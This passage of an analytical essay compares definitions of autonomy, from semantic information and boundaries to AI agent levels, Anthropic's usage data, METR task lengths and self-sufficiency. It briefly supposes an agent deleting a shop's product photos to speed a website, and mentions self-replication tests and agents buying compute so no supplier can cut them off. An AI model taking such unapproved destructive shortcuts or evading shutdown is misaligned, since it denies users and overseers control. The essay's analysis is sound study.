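3. Follow many birds, each in its own forest, and measure their viability at the end of the year.
4. Imagine the same birds and forests, but assign each bird to a forest at random. Every forest still contains hidden food, but the birds' memories no longer match it.
5. Measure viability again. The loss is the *value of information*.

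More birds starve after the scrambling, so the value is high. If we swap rocks between fields, they crumble no faster, so the value is very low. It is also low for hurricanes when measured over an hour, as long as we move them to places that also have warm water and cool air.

For viability, Kolchinsky and Wolpert use negative entropy. A living bird has to stay within a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of its atoms, while its remains could be in any of vastly more. The more birds die, the more uncertain we are about the state they will be in. If X is the system's state at the end of the period, then

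value of information = H(X after scrambling) − H(X without scrambling).

The value can be negative. A mutant bacterium that detects food and swims away from it would do better if it knew less.

Not everything an agent knows is useful, so they also scramble the connections partially, to find the smallest amount of information that preserves viability. They call this amount semantic information. In a simple model, an agent starts in the middle of a row of five places, and one of them, chosen at random, contains food. The agent knows which one, so it has log₂ 5, or about 2.32, bits of information about the food's location. But it can eat food that is one place away, so it only needs to know whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or in between. That takes about 1.37 bits, or 59% of what it knows. Scrambling the connections completely reduces the agent's viability by about 22.1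 bits, because an agent that goes the wrong way usually starves.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that a system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a lot of semantic information. This nearly reverses the idea that autonomy is statistical independence. One version of their measure starts from J, summed over the period, and counts the useful part in the agent's favour, whereas a definition based on independence would count J against it.

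The test measures how much the agent's survival depends on knowing its particular surroundings, not how much it depends on supplies. A hurricane can't last long without heat from the sea, but any warm sea will do. The bird's forest contains as much food after the scrambling as before.

A high score on this measure can reflect danger rather than autonomy, because the more secure an agent is, the less it may need to know. If the agent in the model could always reach the food without moving, its knowledge wouldn't help it survive and it would score 0. Raz's hunted woman would score very high, because she would soon die if she lost track of the animal, but Raz thinks she isn't autonomous at all.

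Survival may also be the wrong goal. A hunger striker uses what she knows about her food to refuse it, so the value of her information is negative, like the mutant bacterium's. Yet most people would regard the strike as evidence that she governs herself. She might score higher on the amount of semantic information, which counts bits that harm her as well as bits that help, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert leave open which measure is best for identifying agents. Collier's definition has the same problem, because it requires a system to enhance its survival. These definitions suit bacteria much better than people, who often care about other things more than staying alive.

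### A cell, a rock and a prisoner

The definitions disagree even about simple cases. Suppose the prisoner is healthy and guards bring him the same meals whichever cell he is in. Critch defines living systems rather than autonomy, but his conditions are a more exact version of Lakin's idea.

| Definition | Cell | Rock | Prisoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisational closure | Autonomous | Not autonomous | Autonomous |
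| Lakin's boundary | Mostly autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous within his skin |
| Critch's boundary | Qualifies, with some leakage | May qualify | Qualifies |
| Kolchinsky and Wolpert's test | High score | Score near zero | Low score over a month |

The rock is a problem for definitions based on boundaries. Very little outside the rock controls what happens inside it, so on Lakin's definition it is more autonomous than the bacterium. Critch's decision rule was meant to exclude things that don't make decisions, but he allows any rule that predicts the system well, and "stay as you are" predicts a rock very well.

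None of the definitions explains how prison reduces a prisoner's autonomy. His body still makes its own parts and his skin is intact, so he is as autonomous as a free man under the definitions based on closure and boundaries. The survival test does distinguish the two, since a free man who woke up in a random town would lose his home, his job and everyone he could ask for help. But the prisoner scores low because his keepers feed him reliably, not because they lock him in. A rich man whose servants follow him everywhere would score low too. If the guards stopped bringing food and hid it around the prison, the prisoner's score would rise, though nobody would say he had become more autonomous.

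Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention the case of a diabetic with an artificial pancreas, a device that measures her blood glucose and delivers insulin. We could also apply the test by scrambling the device's information about her instead of her information about the world. If her viability falls, her survival depends on something else keeping track of her. We would see the same pattern if we scrambled parents' information about their infant. This version of the test would measure being in someone's care, which the ordinary version misses.

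### Where does the agent end?

Is the artificial pancreas part of the diabetic or part of her environment? Every measure in this section needs an answer before it can begin. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that the answer depends on a choice, and that the same is true of whether something is an agent at all. They adopt a common account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts what it does to pursue them. Then they argue that we can't check any of these conditions without first adopting a reference frame, meaning a set of prior commitments about what to count:

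- **Boundary.** The physicist Niels Bohr described a person using a stick. Depending on the activity, we might count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
- **Source of action.** A bird flaps its own wings, while a wall falls because a wrecking ball hits it. But methods for finding agents in a causal model can give different answers when we describe the same situation with different variables.
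- **Goals.** A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20°C behaves as if its goal were 20°C, and a rock behaves as if it wanted to roll downhill. We need some further principle to dismiss these goals as meaningless.
- **Adaptation.** A program that always gives the same output for the same input adapts if any change of output counts, but not if only a change in its rule counts.

Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument and say a formal proof is still to come. They describe the choice of frame as arbitrary, which may be too strong. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but a car's speed relative to the road is an objective fact. However, physicists can convert a speed from one frame to another, and nobody has yet worked out how to do this for agency.

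A biologist could reply that a cell makes its own boundary, the membrane. This is the best argument that some boundaries are more natural than others. It works less well for a pregnant woman, and one commenter on Critch's post asked how a theory of boundaries should describe a baby that gradually acquires its own boundary. Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose choosing the boundary and period that give the most semantic information, which would be less subjective. But they leave the details to future work, and the result would still depend on their choice of viability measure.

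Whether an agent counts as independent can depend on where we draw its boundary. If the diabetic's boundary is her skin, she depends on the device every hour. If the device is part of her, she needs nothing from outside to regulate her blood sugar until the insulin or the battery runs out. We could make her count as self-sufficient to any degree we liked by extending the boundary to include the pharmacy, the factory and the power station, without changing anything in her life. So a score for independence means little unless we know where the boundary is, and we can't fairly compare a farmer whose tools count as part of him with a violinist whose violin doesn't.

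Some boundaries are still worse than others for a given question. Someone planning for power cuts should put the device outside the boundary, because they need to know whether it will keep working. Someone asking whether the diabetic runs her own life might reasonably put it inside, along with her glasses. But if we put the kind master inside the same boundary as his slave, we would measure the pair as having no master, even though he still has power over her.

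## What do definitions of AI agents' autonomy measure?

A machine's owner can make it more capable without letting it act more freely, and vice versa. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) starts from this difference in criticising the term "autonomous system". It points out that "autonomous" has two everyday senses. One is self-sufficiency, the ability to take care of oneself, as when French speakers call someone who can live alone *autonome*. The other is self-directedness, or freedom from outside control, as in an autonomous region.

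### Able to act and allowed to act

NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than NASA let them do. A mistake would have been very expensive, so a large team of engineers managed them closely. The rovers were high on self-sufficiency and low on self-directedness, which Bradshaw and colleagues call under-reliance. They call the reverse over-trust. A robot vacuum cleaner that roams an empty house is highly self-directed because nobody is there to stop it, but it isn't very self-sufficient if it gets stuck on the same rug every morning.

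Bradshaw and colleagues define self-sufficiency as taking care of oneself, but their examples mostly show competence, the ability to do a task without help. A factory robot may weld perfectly for years but be useless without mains power, while a rover with solar panels supplies its own electricity. Both are competent, but only the rover is self-sufficient in the sense of supplying what it needs to run. This difference matters for AI agents, which can be very competent but own nothing.

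Bradshaw and colleagues reject any single scale of autonomy and cite a 2012 US Defense Science Board task force that told the Department of Defense to stop debating levels. One reason is that a mission consists of many simultaneous functions, and people and machines may share each one differently. A drone might hold its altitude unaided, propose a route for someone to approve, and leave any decision to fire to a person in the same minute, so any single level assigned to the whole drone would be wrong for most of its functions.

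Autonomy also depends on the situation. A thermostat controls the temperature of a living room well but would fail outdoors in Antarctica. When a machine takes over a task, the person who used to do it has to set the machine's goals and notice when it goes wrong. Bradshaw and colleagues conclude that "full autonomy", in the usual simple sense, is barely possible and not always desirable.

### Five roles for the user

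Levels of autonomy came back into use with AI agents, which are programs built on AI models that can take actions such as running code or browsing the web. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without user involvement. The user is the person or other AI agent that makes the initial request. The paper's example of a request is to explain how generative AI has affected the US economy.

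| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and runs the research, with the agent's help on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Edits the agent's plan, does some of the work and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Comments on the plan and the findings, but can't take over |
| 4 | Approver | Provides passwords and confirms important steps |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity log and can only switch the agent off |

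The agent has the same model, tools and computer at every level, and Feng and colleagues use this to argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. They are right that a developer can make even the most capable agent ask before every step. A developer can also let a weak agent run without asking, which Feng and colleagues accept may work for simple tasks. On harder tasks, the weak agent would be highly autonomous by their definition but would do the job badly, much like the vacuum cleaner.

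They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which is the capacity to act intentionally. They think an agent with few tools has less agency. A program that can use only a calculator but does sums in the background all day has little agency and a lot of autonomy. The levels avoid one of Bradshaw and colleagues' objections because they rank only how involved the user is. They don't avoid the objection about simultaneous functions, since an agent could read websites at level 5 while it waits for permission to make a payment.

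In the three-place form, B is always the user here. An agent that needs another AI agent's approval for everything it does is at level 4, even if no human has looked at its work for a month. A level 5 agent is "fully autonomous" only in the sense that nobody steers it while it works. It still has a user who gave it a task and can switch it off. Republican theorists would say that this user has the same kind of power over the agent as a benevolent master has over a slave, although an agent without interests may have nothing to lose by it.

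To find out an agent's level, Feng and colleagues suggest an "assisted evaluation":

1. Run the agent on a set of tasks without any user involvement. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is at level 5.
2. If it fails, let a user approve or reject its actions, as at level 4. If it still fails, add the kind of help that users give at level 3, and so on.
3. Assign the level at which it first succeeds.

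This procedure mixes up the two things it was meant to separate. One agent may fail the first round because its developers made it stop and ask, and another because it isn't good enough to finish alone. Both would get a lower level, though the second might have gone on making mistakes without consulting anyone.

In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Stein, Cihon and colleagues instead propose reading the code that runs the agent and scoring it for impact and oversight. Feng and colleagues object that code doesn't capture how users and agents interact. But if autonomy depends on how an agent is designed, the code may be better evidence of it than the agent's success rate.

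### How long agents run and how often people step in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looks at how people use agents rather than how developers design them. Anthropic makes the Claude models and Claude Code, a programming agent. The paper uses "autonomy" informally to mean how far an agent operates independently of human direction and oversight. It treats autonomy as a feature of each deployment that depends on the model, the user and the product.

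Anthropic's simplest measure of autonomy is the length of a turn, the time from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, before declining somewhat. This length didn't jump when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks greater capability can't be the only explanation for the rise.

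Anthropic calls turn length an imperfect proxy of autonomy, partly because better models may finish the same work sooner. It also sells a faster version of one model that generates text 2.5 times as quickly. A 45-minute turn spent only on generating text would take the faster version 18 minutes. Measured by turn length, that version would be much less autonomous, although the user would have the same control over it.

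How often people step in is also hard to interpret. New users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent run and intervene when something goes wrong. So a low interruption rate could mean that someone is approving every step or that nobody is watching.

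Between August and December, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, as Bradshaw and colleagues said of the rovers. The staff data fit this conclusion, but also the simpler explanation that a more competent agent needs less correction.

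Agents limit their own autonomy too. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. The most common reason, in 35% of cases, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. An agent that asks about a choice that matters to the user may do its job better than one that guesses, but its turn will be shorter.

The study covers only one company's models, and Claude made the classifications, including how complex a task was and whether a person was involved. For agents built by Anthropic's customers, the company could see single actions but not whole sessions. A customer's employee might check everything later without leaving a trace in the data.

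### Does Claude lead a quarter of Anthropic's research?

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, the index uses a scale that the research organisation Epoch AI developed. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy without a human in the loop). At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of the work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

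Anthropic put 26% of the work at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above. No area had reached AL5, which, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, would also require a system to identify the problem itself and deploy the solution. Mint also reports that Anthropic based the index on internal records, including Slack messages.

The word "leads" may suggest more than its definition does. A builder who turns an architect's sketch into a house leads the construction in this sense, though he didn't decide that a house was needed. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. The rise since February is large enough that an error of a few percentage points wouldn't change the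 overall finding, but a consistent bias in the ratings could.

Anthropic also reported how it oversees these agents, about 30,000 of which were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checks all their actions before they take effect, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000. The agents are almost completely free if we count only actual interference. But the monitor could have stopped any of those decisions, so they have no freedom from it if we count the power to interfere.

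METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, has since examined Anthropic's research. It found that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that METR also concluded that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Both findings can be true, because an assistant can double a researcher's speed without being able to replace her. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

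### A long task is not a long time alone

METR is best known for a chart of the length of task that AI models can complete, where "length" means how long the task takes a human, not how long a model can work alone. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model might finish such a task in 20 minutes. Anthropic's February study makes this distinction clearly, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is less careful, and describes METR's result for a later model as showing that it "could work for" at least 16 hours.

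Long multiplication shows the difference between how long a task takes a person and how long an agent can work alone. Multiplying two hundred-digit numbers by hand takes 10,000 single-digit multiplications. At two seconds each, these would take a person about five and a half hours, without counting the additions. A computer can do the whole task in far less than a second, but nobody would say that it can work independently for five hours. Conversely, an agent that watches an inbox for a month and forwards urgent messages works alone all month on tasks that would each take a person a few seconds.

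METR's usual estimates are also for a 50% success rate. An agent that does two such tasks in a row will get both right only a quarter of the time, if the outcomes are independent. A user who can't judge the results would be unwise to let the agent do these tasks unsupervised. The tests also leave out some of what makes supervision necessary. Lee points out that their tasks are well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify, whereas at work the goal may change halfway through and people may disagree about whether the result is good.

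Task length therefore measures competence. A developer can use it to estimate how much freedom an agent might use well, but it doesn't measure the freedom the agent has. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* similarly argues that capability benchmarks in general may not reflect how much work AI does in practice. It proposes also tracking other measures, such as how researchers spend their time.

### Chips, electricity and money

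None of these measures covers whether an agent can supply its own needs. An AI agent needs chips, electricity, cooling and a network connection, and people provide nearly all of them. The electricity depends on power stations, and somebody has to replace chips that fail.

Writers who ask whether AI could do without such people sometimes mean whether it could run the physical economy it depends on. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes a path on which AI first directs human workers and later directs robots that build more robots. This would make a whole industry, rather than a single agent, fully self-sufficient.

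Another measure of autonomy is whether an agent could earn money and pay for its own computing. Feng and colleagues mention that companies' safety frameworks use the ability to generate revenue autonomously as one threshold for risk. But Feng and colleagues think a pass-or-fail test is misleading, because an agent that needs a user to click "approve" once before it can earn money may be about as risky as one that needs no approval.

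The evidence on whether AI agents can earn income is mixed. In 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its office, where people stocked the shelves, and the shop lost money. The same year, the UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench tested agents on the skills they would need to keep copies of themselves running. The agents managed many of the separate steps but had trouble with others, such as identity checks. Models have improved a great deal since then, so neither result is a good guide to what they can do now.

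An agent with an income might be able to buy computing from many companies. Like the trading city, it would not be self-sufficient, but no single supplier could stop it by refusing to sell. People who worry about such an agent are therefore worried about its security against being cut off, and its dependence on the electricity grid would do little to reassure them.

### One night's work

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to make a shop's website load twice as fast, then goes to bed. By the time she gets up, the agent has worked for eight hours on servers she rents from a cloud company, and nobody has sent it a message.

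| What we measure | Is the agent autonomous? |
|---|---|
| Freedom from direction while it works | Yes |
| Competence | Yes, if the website really is twice as fast |
| Length of turn | Yes, more than ten times the 45 minutes that one turn in a thousand exceeded |
| Feng and colleagues' levels | Level 4 or 5 |
| Anthropic's index | AL4 at most |
| Length of task for a human | No answer |
| Choice of its own goals | No |
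| Self-sufficiency | No |
| Freedom from other agents' power | No |

The agent's level is uncertain because a level 4 agent that never needed approval would leave the same record as a level 5 agent that never seeks it. To tell them apart, we would have to know what the agent would have done if it had needed a password, for example. Dependence theory distinguishes self-sufficiency in actions from self-sufficiency in resources. The agent can perform every action in its plan but doesn't control the servers, so it is action-autonomous and resource-dependent.

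We can change one of these answers without changing most of the others. If the developer stays up and watches the agent without intervening, it is under closer oversight but no more or less competent. If the agent owns the servers, it depends less on the cloud company, but the developer still chooses its task and can stop it.

Decisions about goals are harder to separate from decisions about how to reach them. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people typically make most decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most decisions about how to do it. Castelfranchi would call Claude's autonomy here executive rather than motivational. But an agent could speed up the developer's website by deleting all the product photographs. That is a decision about how to reach her goal, and she would certainly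 have wanted a say in it.

People can therefore argue about "full autonomy" without disagreeing about any particular property. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues argued in 2025 that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, because the risks to people grow as users give up control. People who want such agents often want them to be competent or to work without constant direction. Bradshaw and colleagues mention that NASA designed software for distant spacecraft that had to respond to problems before a signal could reach Earth and return. Feng and colleagues suggest that users could make results worse by intervening in work too complex for them to understand. Neither argument requires an agent that nobody can stop, so someone can accept both and still object to unstoppable agents.

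But the two sides are partly talking about the same thing. People tend to supervise less closely when an agent rarely makes mistakes, and Feng and colleagues worry that bored users will approve whatever it proposes. The rising interruption rate in Claude Code is some evidence against this, though it comes from programmers, who can usually test whether the code works. The developer also has less control than the table implies, because she was asleep that night and could have stopped the agent only if something had woken her.
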